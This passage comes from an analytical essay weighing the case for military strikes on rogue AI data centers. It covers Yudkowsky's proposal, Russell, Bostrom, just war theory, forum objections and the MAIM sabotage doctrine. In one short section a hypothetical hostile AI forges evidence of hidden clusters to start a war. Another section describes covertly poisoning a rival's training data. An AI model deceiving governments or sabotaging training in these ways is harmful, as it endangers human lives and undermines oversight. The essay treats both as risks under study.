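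*Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (Perkins, 1994) shows that for most of this period Russell expected the threat to work. In a 1947 speech he called it "highly probable" that the Soviet government would give way. By 5 May 1948 he had changed his mind, writing to Walter W. Marseille, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war." Military strategists had told him that neither air power nor atomic bombs could yet stop Soviet troops from overrunning Western Europe as far as the English Channel. He wrote that the first atomic bombs would have to fall on Western Europe because Russia was out of range. Russell thought an invaded Western Europe would be lost to civilization for centuries. He still concluded that "even at such a price" war would be worthwhile, though he now saw advantages in waiting until the West was stronger.

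His estimate of the harm had risen enormously in three years without changing his conclusion, as the model predicts. Someone who believes the alternative is the end of civilization will find almost any war worth fighting, so a higher estimate of the harm makes little difference.

Scholars still disagree about whether Russell advocated preventive war. Perkins thinks he did, conditionally. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, argues that Russell proposed only a threat, and that its purpose was to prevent war. Blitz draws on the moral philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought it can be right to threaten what it would be wrong to do, because the threat may achieve a good result without doing harm. Anyone who wants states to be willing to bomb data centers, but hopes they never will, can use the same defense. But a government that makes the threat has to decide what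 to do if it fails, and at that point it needs the full argument for the strike. Russell accepted this, telling an interviewer in 1959 that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called."

The war Russell expected did not come. According to Blitz, he listed six possible futures in 1948. Of these, he most wanted a stable division of the world between the two blocs, but he thought it unlikely, and wrote of the alternative, "I expect a war." The blocs coexisted for some forty years until Soviet communism collapsed, which he had also considered highly improbable. At least in these texts, he never said that war was nearly certain, and someone who thinks an event more likely than not will often be wrong. His error is therefore only modest evidence against confident predictions of doom.

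John von Neumann, a founder of game theory who helped shape early American nuclear strategy, is a better example of near-certainty. He reportedly said it was "absolutely certain" that there would be a nuclear war and that everyone would die in it. He also wanted to attack first: "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" Both remarks are secondhand. If he meant them, one of the ablest mathematicians of the century was certain of an extinction that has not happened in the seven decades since. Had the United States taken his advice, it would have killed millions of people to prevent that extinction.

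Defenders of Yudkowsky can reply that the world came close to nuclear war several times and may have been lucky. They can add that nuclear war depends on someone deciding to start it, and leaders who understood the danger had strong reasons not to, whereas a laboratory that builds superintelligence might kill everyone without anybody having decided to. Because of this difference, the Cold War doesn't refute the argument about AI. But it does show that intelligent people can list the possible futures carefully and still badly underestimate the likelihood of the one that happens.

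### Bostrom's case of 2002

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that states should keep "a last-resort readiness for preemptive action" against technologies that could end humanity. In his example, a leading laboratory has developed a nanotechnology machine that can build almost any structure atom by atom. Experts can predict that self-copying devices that destroy the biosphere will be much easier to make than a defense against them. Designs for such devices may already be on the internet, and other laboratories will soon have the machine too. Most countries agree to limit its use, but some refuse.

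Bostrom thought the coalition should first press the holdouts to join and, if persuasion failed, use or threaten force. He argued that the need to prevent the destruction of humanity overrides the usual moral prohibition on violating sovereignty. He considered a country's mere decision to go ahead without adequate regulation an act of aggression, since it would endanger the rest of the world more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. The force should be no greater than necessary, and compensation might be appropriate for the country's people, many of whom would bear no blame for their leaders' actions. He wanted the public to discuss such cases in advance, because a democracy would otherwise find it hard to act before seeing a demonstration of the danger, which might itself destroy humanity.

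Bostrom's version is more persuasive than Yudkowsky's airstrike clause because it includes the earlier pressure, the limit on force and the compensation. It is also easier to accept because Bostrom stipulates that the technology is deadly, that no defense will be ready, and that other laboratories will soon catch up. A real government would have to find out whether these things were true, and could be wrong about any of them.

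The same essay gives an example of how judgments of danger change. Bostrom recommended developing superintelligence early. He recognized the danger but thought humanity would have to face it at some point, and that superintelligence could help with other risks such as nanotechnology. A coalition following the essay in 2002 might have bombed nanotechnology laboratories to protect the world while speeding up AI development.

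### What just war theory requires

Just war theory concerns when states may fight and what they may do in war. Its best-known modern statement is Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). Walzer allows a state to strike first only when an enemy clearly intends harm and is actively preparing to do it, and waiting would greatly increase the risk. He rejects preventive wars against more distant dangers, because states can always imagine such dangers and would rarely be at peace if they acted on them.

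The legal tradition is stricter still. Blitz quotes the test that Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, set out after British forces destroyed the American ship Caroline in 1837, which required the need for self-defense to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means or moment for deliberation". Blitz also points out that preventive war presupposes certainty about what an opponent will do, and that an attack can make the prediction come true because the victim is likely to fight back.

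A country that builds a rogue data center does not meet Walzer's test of intent, because it wants to cure diseases, make money or gain an advantage over its rivals, and it expects to survive. Albert Einstein, whom Blitz compares with Russell, would have accepted war only against an enemy who aimed to destroy life as such, and the country fails that test even more clearly. The best reply is that intent should matter less when the danger is an accident. If a man is about to set off an explosion because he sincerely believes his experiment is safe, his neighbors may stop him, by force if necessary. That seems right, and it is what Bostrom meant by treating recklessness as aggression, but the example works because everyone can see the explosives.

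One can answer the objection about timing in the same way. States are supposed to wait until an attack is imminent because something may change before then, or milder measures may work. Waiting has no such benefit if the last chance to stop a danger comes long before the danger itself. Destroying a cluster might be easy during construction but useless once a dangerous model has been copied elsewhere. Walzer thought that a state in a "supreme emergency" could break even the rule against attacking civilians, and gave the example of Britain bombing German cities while it faced Nazi Germany alone. Extinction is as serious as a Nazi victory. But Walzer also required the danger to be close, and did not excuse the bombing after Britain had other ways to win.

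Just war theorists also require war to be a last resort. Walzer has pointed out that, taken literally, this would rule out every war, since a government can always send another envoy. The practical question is whether anything milder would work nearly as well. In the model, when p = 0.99, a strike that removes only 0.14% of the risk would pass. But if an embargo on chips could remove 60% of the risk without a war, p would fall to about 40%, and a strike would then have to remove at least 21% of the remaining risk, a share about 150 times as large. A person who is certain of doom therefore has as much reason as anyone to find out whether the embargo would work, and cannot simply compare bombing with doing nothing.

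The condition in the model resembles proportionality, the requirement that a war should not do more harm than it prevents, but most just war theorists don't simply add up deaths. They think killing people is worse than failing to save them, and that it matters which people a state kills.

Some of the engineers who run a rogue data center contribute to the danger, even if unknowingly. Many philosophers allow force against such an innocent threat. In Robert Nozick's example, someone has thrown a man down a well, and he will crush the person at the bottom unless that person destroys him with a ray gun. The cleaners in the building and the families next door threaten nobody. Under the traditional rule, an attacker may cause their deaths as a foreseen side effect but may not aim at them. Walzer adds that the attacker must accept some risk to its own forces to reduce such deaths. A government could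 probably meet this standard by giving a warning and striking an evacuated building at night.

By contrast, the victims of a nuclear war would include billions of people who had nothing to do with either side, and no warning could protect them from famine. The country that retaliated would bear most of the blame, as Yudkowsky implied when he said that the other side would initiate the exchange. But a government that foresees the retaliation still has to weigh it, just as police must consider what a hostage-taker will do before they storm a building.

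Near-certain doom strengthens the case for force so much because the model leaves out people who die in the war if AI would have killed them anyway. This is morally doubtful. It is murder to kill a patient who has a month to live, and if extinction is ten years away, someone who dies in a nuclear war tomorrow loses those ten years. If every war death counts in full, the condition becomes p·s > w·L, and at p = 0.99 the strike must remove about 12% of the extinction risk, almost ninety times as much as before. A strike that did so would still meet the condition, but the argument no longer supports desperate measures with a tiny chance of success.

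A defender can answer that killing one patient to save others uses him for their benefit, whereas each person on Earth might choose a strike that raises everyone's chances of survival. This is a serious reply, and if it holds, near-certainty would matter as much as the model implies. But it works only for people who would believe the estimate if they understood the evidence, and most experts say they don't believe it.

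### Acting on an estimate that most experts reject

Few AI researchers share Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom. He may still be right, since majorities of experts have been wrong before. But a government minister who cannot judge the technical arguments has to decide how much weight to give his view.

Suppose she thinks there is one chance in five that Yudkowsky is right and p is 99%, and four chances in five that p is 5%. The comparison of expected deaths depends only on her average value of p, which is about 24%. With the earlier figures for war, a strike must then remove about 44% of the extinction risk. She can support a strike without sharing Yudkowsky's certainty, but she should want strong evidence that it would reduce the risk by that much.

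American policy has varied on how much certainty a state needs before starting a preventive war. Blitz quotes NSC-68, a secret strategy paper of 1950, which rejected a surprise attack on the Soviet Union partly because many people would doubt that the government had tried every reasonable way to reach a peaceful settlement. NSC-68 also said that responsibility for such an attack would be "morally corrosive" for Americans. The Bush administration took the opposite view in its national security strategy of 2002: "The greater the threat, the greater is the risk of inaction." It wanted the option to act even when the time and place of an attack remained uncertain. The following year it invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction, but American forces found no stockpiles. The risk of inaction does grow with the threat, and the model contains the same idea. But a government can believe in a great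 threat that does not exist, and the greater it imagines the threat to be, the less evidence it will feel it needs.

A rule that lets states act on their own estimates would apply to every state. A government nearly certain that a foreign virus laboratory would cause a fatal pandemic could bomb it on the same grounds. If many states make their own estimates, the one with the most alarming estimate attacks first, and that estimate is the most likely to be wrong. Russell seems to have seen part of this problem. Perkins reports that Russell set four conditions for a justified war by a world government: the other state could not be persuaded peacefully, the war was winnable without complete exhaustion, the world government was democratic, and the purpose was a system in which war was less likely. The requirement of democracy was presumably meant to stop a single power from deciding for everyone.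 A coalition that included China would not meet it, though the coalition would at least have to convince several governments with very different interests.

In Yudkowsky's scenario, the major powers have already come to believe in the danger and agreed on a halt, so he would no longer be alone in his estimate of the risk. The estimate might still be wrong, and a country that refused to halt would still reject it, but the case for force would be much stronger than the case for a single state using force on its own today.

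A good reply to the whole objection is that doing nothing favors the lower estimate. If a company or country goes ahead because it puts the risk at 1%, it imposes that estimate on billions of people who never agreed to it, including those who put the risk at 99%. Nobody has explained why the optimists may gamble with everyone's lives while the pessimists must wait for a consensus. This is a strong argument for requiring anyone who trains powerful AI to accept limits and inspection. It gives less support to bombing, because if the AI turns out to have been safe, a country can recover from an unnecessary inspection, but the deaths from an unnecessary war are permanent.

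## Objections from 2023: bluff, escalation and nuclear war

A day after the TIME article appeared, the pseudonymous critic titotal (2023) posted *Nuclear brinksmanship is not a good AI x-risk strategy* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good. The post raised four objections to the airstrike clause. Yudkowsky had not yet clarified what he meant, but titotal correctly guessed that he wanted states to threaten data centers even in nuclear-armed countries.

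titotal conceded in the post that the proposal plausibly makes sense for someone who puts the chance of catastrophe near 100%. Most people on the forum put the risk much lower, and titotal was arguing from their point of view. The concession was too generous, because most of the objections also apply to someone who puts the chance at 99%.

### An ultimatum to Silicon Valley

Suppose Xi Jinping declares AI an imminent threat to humanity and gives the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research, or China will bomb data centers in Silicon Valley. titotal put the chance that the Americans would comply below 1%. They would suspect a bluff and expect that giving in would bring more ultimatums, from China and every other country that saw the tactic work. They would more likely speed up their AI research in the hope of a defense against nuclear weapons, neglect safety, and hide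 their data centers. After six months, China would have to back down or bomb California. A coalition of many countries would face the same choice if a nuclear power refused to join.

In the model of expected deaths, this objection concerns s, the share of the extinction risk that an action removes, and w, the chance that it starts a nuclear war. A threat that nobody obeys removes no risk and can still lead to war. Suppose that compliance would remove 30% of the risk peacefully, while refusal would remove none of it and carry a 10% chance of a war that kills 60% of humanity. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% should make the threat only if compliance is more than about 64% likely. That threshold falls to about 17% if the chance of extinction is 50%, and to 0.2% if it is 99%.

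The prediction that the Americans would speed up and hide is harder for that person to dismiss. If doom is 99% likely, humanity has a 1% chance of survival. If the threat has a 1% chance of working, and a refusal would cut that chance of survival below about 0.75%, the threat does more harm than good. Nobody can estimate such small changes, so near-certainty does not settle whether to make the threat.

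The historical record suggests that 1% is too low for threats in general. *Standoffs* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2017) examined 210 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded a change and threatened force, counting a success only if the target met every demand before the challenger used force. Nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20% of the time and other challengers 32%, though the gap was not statistically significant after controlling for other differences. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) found that nuclear threats of this kind worked 30% of the time. Nuclear powers sometimes give way too, as the Soviet Union did when it withdrew its missiles from Cuba in 1962. But few of these demands were as large as the abolition of a country's leading industry, and even among demands as small as the release of a captured ship, many failed.

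Sechser and Fuhrmann think nuclear threats usually fail because the challenger's own survival is rarely at stake, and because nuclear weapons are useless for seizing territory or freeing hostages. Neither reason applies well to Yudkowsky's scenario. The allies would believe their survival was at stake, and a conventional missile can destroy a data center whether or not the host gives in. RobertM, a commenter on titotal's post, similarly argued that the coalition would be trying to stop a training run and would have no reason to follow one demand with another.

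In response, titotal compared two treaties, identical except for a clause in one that requires its members to bomb data centers in nuclear-armed countries. The clause applies only if a nuclear power builds a large cluster and every other measure fails, and the coalition would then be in China's position in the example. It might work after a "warning shot" in which an AI trained on a cluster of GPT-4's size killed millions, because both sides would then see such clusters as weapons. The comparison leaves out deterrence, since a nuclear power that believed the clause might never build the cluster.

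### Why a clear warning may not be believed

The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence, which discourages someone from acting, from "compellence", which makes someone change what they are already doing. Perkovich (2017) explains in *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* that compellence is harder because people take greater risks to keep what they have than to gain something new. China's ultimatum is compellence, since the Americans already have their AI industry. A coalition that announces its policy before a country builds a cluster is practicing deterrence, which should work more often. But several countries already have large clusters, and closing those would require compellence. *Credible Commitments*, a set of university lecture notes, recommends promises over threats for compellence.

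In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling wrote that when Churchill said the British would fight on the beaches, nobody supposed he had spent the night recalculating whether it was worthwhile. Britain's declaration of war over Poland, by contrast, was a choice, and a government that threatens war by choice has to keep the threat "from sounding like a bluff". Yudkowsky wants the threat against a rogue data center to be as believable as Churchill's. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he would have the allies say they are acting "out of terror for our lives and the lives of our children". Other governments would probably see the threat as closer to Britain's choice over Poland, because the data center is in another country and has not hurt anyone.

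Yudkowsky's remedy is to state the threat plainly and early. The political scientist James Fearon showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why that may not be enough. In one of his examples, two states are dividing $100. Each has an even chance of winning the money in a war that would cost each side $20, so each expects $30 from fighting. Both would do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30. They may fight anyway, because each knows its own resolve better than the other does and gains by exaggerating it. If governments lose nothing by announcing a red line, a timid one will announce the same line as a determined one, and a rival can't tell them apart by what they announce.

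Clear warnings help only if the other side believes them. In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders largely discounted the warning. Three days before it, their foreign secretary had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Yudkowsky blames a lack of clarity for the war over Poland, but a reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* objected that Hitler believed his foreign minister, who told him the British were bluffing. Yudkowsky also attributes Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 to a diplomatic misunderstanding. He may be right about the invasion, but Iraq then refused a very clear American demand to withdraw.

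To be believed, a government has to do something that a less determined one would avoid, such as mobilizing troops or staking its leaders' careers on the outcome. Fearon points out that such signals can make war more likely, since they make it harder to back down. A coalition enforcing a halt would have an unusually good signal, because its members would have closed their own AI projects at enormous cost. China sends no such signal in titotal's example, which doesn't mention China closing its own laboratories. But giving up profits to avoid extinction shows only that a government is afraid of AI, not that it would risk its cities.

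Two states may also fail to keep a bargain that both prefer to war, because nobody can enforce it. The fear that one ultimatum will lead to another is one such problem. A host might also suspect that coalition members were secretly training models, and the coalition might suspect that the host would restart its project later. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that such commitment problems, even more than bluffing, create a significant risk of war before anyone builds superintelligence. Inspections on the coalition's own territory would therefore make its demands more credible, as well as catching cheats.

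### Whether an alarmed world would need to bomb

According to titotal, if people were frightened enough of AI to risk nuclear war, governments would have much better options. They could spend billions or trillions of dollars on making AI safe and bring in many times more researchers. They could also impose sanctions on a holdout, cut its internet access, or stop its chip supply. The chance of catastrophe depends on what people do about it, so most people's estimates would be lower in that situation.

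This objection concerns p, the chance of extinction if other states leave the data center alone, and it matters most to people whose estimates of p are high. If research or a chip embargo lowered p from 99%, a strike would have to remove a much larger share of the risk to be worthwhile. Someone who puts p at 10% could not support a strike anyway, given the earlier figures for a war with Russia.

Yudkowsky could answer that money cannot make AI safe quickly, since he thinks the research may take thirty years. He could add that a holdout by definition does not share the alarm, and may ignore whatever the researchers learn. This is a good reply about research, but not about sanctions and measures on chips, which work whether or not the holdout is alarmed. Another commenter, Daniel_Eth, thought Yudkowsky's proposal already allowed for such measures. He imagined governments asking politely, then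 trying diplomacy, sanctions and military threats before they bombed anything. On this reading, the objection does not defeat the proposal, but the coalition has to show that the milder measures have failed.

### The dispute over whether treaties rest on force

The commenters also argued about whether threatening force was unusual. Larks, like Yudkowsky, compared the halt to domestic law, using the ban on murder as the example. David Mathers replied that this would justify state violence against any threat, while titotal's objections were specific to AI. A commenter called dsj pointed out that most treaties rest on reciprocity or sanctions, not on war. UriKatz thought a treaty could rule out ever starting a nuclear war over AI and still have plenty of other ways to enforce its terms.

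dsj is right about treaties in general, but the usual penalty would not work well for a halt. If a country raises its tariffs in breach of a trade agreement, its partners can raise theirs. The equivalent here would be for the other members to resume training, which people at 99% consider suicidal. They would not carry out that threat, and a cheat would know it. Governments that put the risk at 10% might conceivably carry it out. So near-certain doom does strengthen the case that this particular treaty needs some other penalty, though the penalty could be an embargo.

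Treaties also bind only their members, as Yudkowsky conceded. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons, which the great powers have tolerated. Yudkowsky cannot accept even one such exception to a halt, but that does not oblige countries outside the treaty to comply with it.

### A medical project in Uganda

In one hypothetical case, Uganda builds an AI to find a cure for a disease that is killing its people. Foreign governments with which it has no agreement order it to stop, and bomb it when it refuses. titotal thought this would be morally wrong even if the governments offered compensation. titotal's post appeared a few months after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to effective altruist causes and was accused of fraud. Members of the movement had since insisted that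 good goals do not excuse unethical methods.

This is mainly an objection to the moral premise that states may kill people in a country that has attacked nobody. It also concerns the benefits of safe AI, which the model leaves out. Under the model, the strike would be justified far too easily. Uganda has no nuclear weapons, so w is close to zero. If the project had a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, it would kill about 8,000 people on average, probably many more than would die in the building. Even at one in ten million, the average would be about 800. Weak countries would therefore have little protection even if the estimated chance of catastrophe were moderate, and the moral objection is about equally strong at 10% and at 99%.

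RobertM replied that nobody may force others to play Russian roulette, and that a world agreed on a 10% risk would see advanced AI research that way. He also thought such an innocent case too unlikely to affect the policy. The roulette comparison is fair for a cluster that might produce superintelligence, but much less so for a system trained only on biological data, which Yudkowsky considered exempting from the ban. A coalition could offer Uganda computing time on a supervised cluster, and most governments that really wanted a cure would probably accept. Without such an offer, it would be hard to call the bombing a last resort.

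### False evidence of hidden clusters

The last objection concerns a scenario in which a hostile AI already exists but is short of resources because governments are cooperating against it. The AI could fake evidence that Russia was hiding a computing cluster, and this could lead to war, just as mistaken claims about Iraqi weapons preceded the invasion of 2003. The coalition would demand that Russia dismantle a cluster that did not exist, and the AI might survive the resulting war and finish off humanity. RobertM answered that in such a world everyone would already be doomed, and that a nuclear war would harm the AI as well. Daniel_Eth doubted that an AI able to outwit all of humanity would need this trick.

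Their replies work if the AI is a superintelligence, but a weaker AI might be able to forge evidence without being able to defeat humanity directly. People can also forge evidence or make mistakes, so the objection is stronger if it doesn't depend on a hostile AI. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* lists miscalculation as one of three ways AI may already be making people more likely to start a nuclear war.

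False reports raise the chance of war over the life of the policy and lower the benefit of each strike. The earlier condition for a strike that ends a project for good was c > w·L, where c is the chance that the cluster would produce superintelligence. It took for granted that the cluster exists and that superintelligence means certain death. Let f be the chance that the cluster does not exist, and d the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone. The condition becomes

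d·c·(1 − f) > w·L

If c is 20% and the figures for war are the same as before (w = 20% and L = 60%), someone who puts d at 99% can support the strike only if the chance of a false report is below about 39%, and someone who puts d at 10% cannot support it even if the evidence is perfect. This objection still applies at 99% because near-certainty about superintelligence is not evidence that a particular building contains chips.

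### The North Korean data center

Yudkowsky's 2026 example avoids many of these difficulties. In it, North Korea steals chips and builds an unmonitored data center. The United States and China are on the same side, so North Korea has no powerful protector. China accounts for most of North Korea's trade and could apply severe pressure before any strike. Since the chips are stolen, North Korea could not easily replace them after a strike. The data center's power use would also stand out in a country short of electricity, which would help foreign intelligence services find it.

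The table applies the same inequality, assuming the cluster exists. It shows how likely the cluster must be to produce superintelligence for a strike to be justified. L is 4% for North Korea, from the famine modelers' smallest scenario, and 60% for Russia. For both countries, w is 20%.

| Country | Smallest c if superintelligence is 99% likely to kill everyone | Smallest c if it is 10% likely to |
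|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 0.8% | 8% |
| Russia | 12% | no strike passes |

North Korea might still doubt the threat. In 1968 it seized an American spy ship, the USS Pueblo, and kept it despite American threats. It later built nuclear weapons under decades of American pressure not to. A joint warning from Washington and Beijing would be much harder to ignore, especially if both had shut down their own clusters. Good Authority's *Why nuclear superiority matters for compellence* reanalyzed the record of threats that Sechser and Fuhrmann used and concluded that the balance of nuclear power does matter, which is another reason to expect more success here than against Russia.

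Yudkowsky doubts that North Korea would answer a strike with nuclear weapons, and he has some support, since North Korea has made nuclear threats before without carrying them out. Perkovich recounts that in 2013 Kim Jong Un threatened a pre-emptive nuclear attack unless the United Nations lifted its sanctions or the United States and South Korea scaled back their military exercises. He got neither and did not attack. But a threat to retaliate for an attack on one's own territory is more believable than a threat to win concessions. North Korean commanders might also mistake a missile aimed at the data center for the start of an attack on their leaders or nuclear arsenal. The allies could reduce that danger by announcing the target and time in advance, but this would give North Korea time to move the chips. Even without using nuclear weapons, North Korea could shell Seoul with artillery, so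 South Korea would bear much of the risk of a decision made in Washington and Beijing.

Russia could retaliate on a scale that the coalition might not survive, and no other country has as much economic power over Russia as China has over North Korea. Russia could also bomb a data center or chip factory in an allied country, expecting the allies to stop there for fear of nuclear war. But the allies might strike again, because the Russian cluster would still frighten them. The United States would be even harder to coerce. It is home to Nvidia and several of the leading AI companies, so other countries could not easily cut off its chips, and a coalition without it would be in a position close to China's in titotal's example, where China threatens Silicon Valley. North Korea is much easier to threaten than either country, but it is much less likely than the United States to build a superintelligence.

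## Proposals to strike data centers for national security, 2025 to 2026

Two years after the TIME article, people who work on national defense began to discuss attacks on data centers too. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expected states to sabotage rivals' most advanced AI projects, in the extreme case by physical attack, and wanted governments to prepare for this. Hendrycks has put his own estimate of the chance of catastrophe above 80%, but the argument would also hold for a reader whose estimate was 5%.

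### Why a bid for dominance invites sabotage

Suppose the United States is close to building superintelligence and China is not. If the Americans lose control of the system, it may destroy China along with everyone else. If they keep control, they may be able to find China's missile submarines or shoot down its missiles, and China could no longer deter an attack. The Chinese government loses either way, so it has a reason to stop the project. The American government would have the same reason if China were ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Under MAIM, each state expects its rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance, and so has less reason to make one.

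The earlier test for a strike counted deaths across humanity, but a rival government also cares about what it would lose under foreign domination. Call that loss m, as a share of everything the government wants to protect, and let d again be the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone. If the leading state succeeds, the rival expects to lose

d + (1 − d)·m

Suppose the rival thinks domination would be as bad as a nuclear war that killed 60% of its people, so that m is 0.6. If the project succeeds, the rival's expected loss is 62% if d is 5%, and 99.6% if d is 99%. Suppose also that a strike would end the project for good but carry a 20% chance of such a war. The rival then gains from striking if the project's chance of success is more than 19% when d is 5%, or 12% when d is 99%. So near-certain doom makes little difference to this government. Someone who counted only deaths and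 put d at 5% could not support the strike, however likely the project was to succeed.

This explains why a state might attack, but it is a poor moral justification. Yudkowsky would use force to prevent a far greater loss of life, but at 5%, the rival mostly fears losing power and independence. Walzer rejected preventive wars, including those meant to stop a neighbor from growing too strong.

### The escalation ladder

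*Superintelligence Strategy* describes sabotage as a series of steps. Spies first find out what a rival is building and where. Agents or hackers can then secretly damage the work, for instance by tampering with training data so that the finished model performs badly, and the victim may blame its own engineers. If that fails, the attacker can openly use cyberattacks against the cooling system or a nearby power plant. The next step is a physical attack on the data center, followed by threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, because a training run is delicate and there are many ways to spoil it.

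They proposed several measures to keep this arrangement stable. Governments would make the escalation ladder known in advance, so that a state that discovered a cyberattack on its training run would not mistake it for the start of a war. They would also improve their cyberweapons, so that they could use them before resorting to missiles. Companies would build large data centers far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that a strike would kill fewer people. Rivals would observe one another's projects well enough to tell a bid for dominance from ordinary commercial AI, possibly through inspections.

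Observation probably matters most, because a state that cannot see what its rival is doing has to guess, and it may attack a harmless cluster or miss a dangerous one. Putting data centers in remote places means a strike would kill fewer people. That makes the threat of a strike more believable, but it also removes one reason a government might hesitate to carry it out. Proponents would presumably accept this, since a threat has to be believable to deter. In a crisis, though, a leader with weak evidence will be much more willing to bomb an isolated building in a desert than one in a suburb.

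The scheme does not require a halt. States would continue to train AI until their rivals became frightened enough to interfere. *Superintelligence Strategy* dismissed a voluntary moratorium as implausible because armed forces want some of the capabilities that a moratorium would forbid.

### Prediction and recommendation

People use "MAIM" to mean either a prediction or a policy. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, separates the two. The prediction is that the United States will not develop superintelligence on its own, because other states will threaten or attack its projects. The recommendation is that the United States and China should advance slowly and safely together under that threat, and that people who want a good outcome should help bring this about.

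The prediction depends on four steps. China must believe that American superintelligence would leave it powerless, notice the project in time, and be willing and able to interfere. The Americans must then give way or fail. If each step is 70% likely given the ones before it, the prediction has only a 24% chance of coming true. These figures are invented, but they show that a prediction can easily be wrong even if each step is plausible. The recommendation also requires that living under a constant threat of sabotage be safer than the alternatives, including a treaty.

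MAIM gives no protection against a reckless project if rivals don't interfere, but if they interfere too readily, they may end up at war with the country building the system, even if it would never have worked.

### The same fear as an argument for restraint

The idea that an AI race invites attack is slightly older than MAIM. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) addressed Americans who wanted a crash program to build superintelligence before China. For the sake of argument, they accepted two of the assumptions behind such a program: the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and governments are rational and know this. On those assumptions, China or Russia would see the American program as a threat to its survival, and might decide that a limited attack on data centers or chip factories, perhaps only with conventional weapons or hacking,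 was less dangerous than letting the Americans finish.

Katzke and Futerman listed three ways to escape this danger. Rivals might not realize how important superintelligence was, but the argument for racing assumes they do. The program might stay secret, which is unlikely for something so large. Or rivals might hold back because they expected to win the race themselves, in which case the United States could not count on winning. The race would also make the winner more likely to lose control of its system, and even a controlled superintelligence could concentrate so much power at home that American democracy would not survive.

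Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would agree with much of this, but they concluded that states should organize the threat of sabotage. Katzke and Futerman concluded instead that states should agree not to build the system and check that everyone complies. They described the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side's first choice is for both to hold back, and each will race only if it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so promises are worthless unless breaking them is penalized.

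Which dilemma governments face depends partly on how dangerous they think superintelligence is. Suppose each government values the present situation at 1 and a safe victory in the race at 1.2. It values both defeat and a disaster that destroys the winner at 0. If both race, each has an even chance of getting there first. A government should then hold back if the chance q that its rival also holds back satisfies

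q > 0.6·(1 − d) / (1 − 0.6·(1 − d))

| Chance that superintelligence destroys everyone (d) | Trust needed to hold back (q) |
|---|---|
| 5% | no amount is enough |
| 20% | 92% |
| 50% | 43% |
| 90% | 6% |
| 99% | 0.6% |

If governments put the chance of AI doom below about 17%, each prefers to race even if it is sure the other will not. At 99%, each should hold back even if it almost completely distrusts the other, because winning would kill it too. Governments that shared Yudkowsky's view would therefore have little need to threaten one another. Force would matter mainly against a government that thought the danger was small, the kind of holdout he had in mind. At moderate estimates, inspections could achieve much of what he wanted airstrikes to achieve, since they give each side better grounds to trust the other.

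Katzke and Futerman did not commit to a figure for the loss of control. They counted war and the concentration of power as further harms of racing, which would make holding back more attractive at low values of d than the table suggests. Lawyers who work on war and security have taken up the same idea. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries.

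*The Manhattan Trap* assumes that inspectors could easily distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI because the project would be separate from the rest of the economy. That looks doubtful, since companies train their most capable models to sell them. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) gives a more pessimistic assessment, describing traditional arms control as a poor fit for this technology. It suggests new arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. If inspectors can't reliably tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI, trust will be harder to establish, and a government choosing targets for sabotage would have the same problem.

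### Escalation, shrinking clusters and the will to fight

*Against Racing to AGI* (July 2025) raises two difficulties for deterrence by sabotage, one of which is escalation. The escalation ladder works only if both sides agree about which step they are on, and the attacker cannot control how the victim interprets an attack. A cyberattack on a power plant that supplies a data center may also cut off a hospital or a radar station, and the victim may retaliate against something the attacker considers far more valuable. Publishing the ladder helps prevent honest misunderstandings, but a government that thinks its project is harmless, or essential to its survival, may not accept that anyone has a right to take the steps listed.

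The other difficulty is that developers may rely less on large data centers as training methods improve. This is a serious problem for a halt that has to last thirty years. It is less serious for MAIM, at least for a while, because a state that wants to dominate its rivals has to stay ahead of them and will usually want all the chips it can get, however efficient its methods are. MAIM could therefore concentrate on the largest projects. That would fail if one laboratory secretly found a much better method that needed only a modest cluster, and such a breakthrough is also the most likely way to get far ahead.

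*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) doubts that nuclear powers would fight a preventive war over AI. The United States had a monopoly on atomic bombs for four years and did not use it to stop the Soviet Union from building its own, though Russell and von Neumann saw reasons to. A leader who considers bombing an American or Chinese data center must weigh a possible defeat some years away, which experts dispute, against a war that could start the same day. Most leaders would probably wait for better evidence, by which time a strike might be too late.

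The best reply is that most of MAIM falls short of war. States already spy on and hack one another without fighting, and damaging a training run would be a small provocation compared with bombing a building. Doubts about whether a state would launch a physical attack therefore don't rule out the milder methods. But if neither side believes the threat of a physical attack, the milder methods have to succeed on their own, and a determined state could defend itself against them with better security and backup copies.

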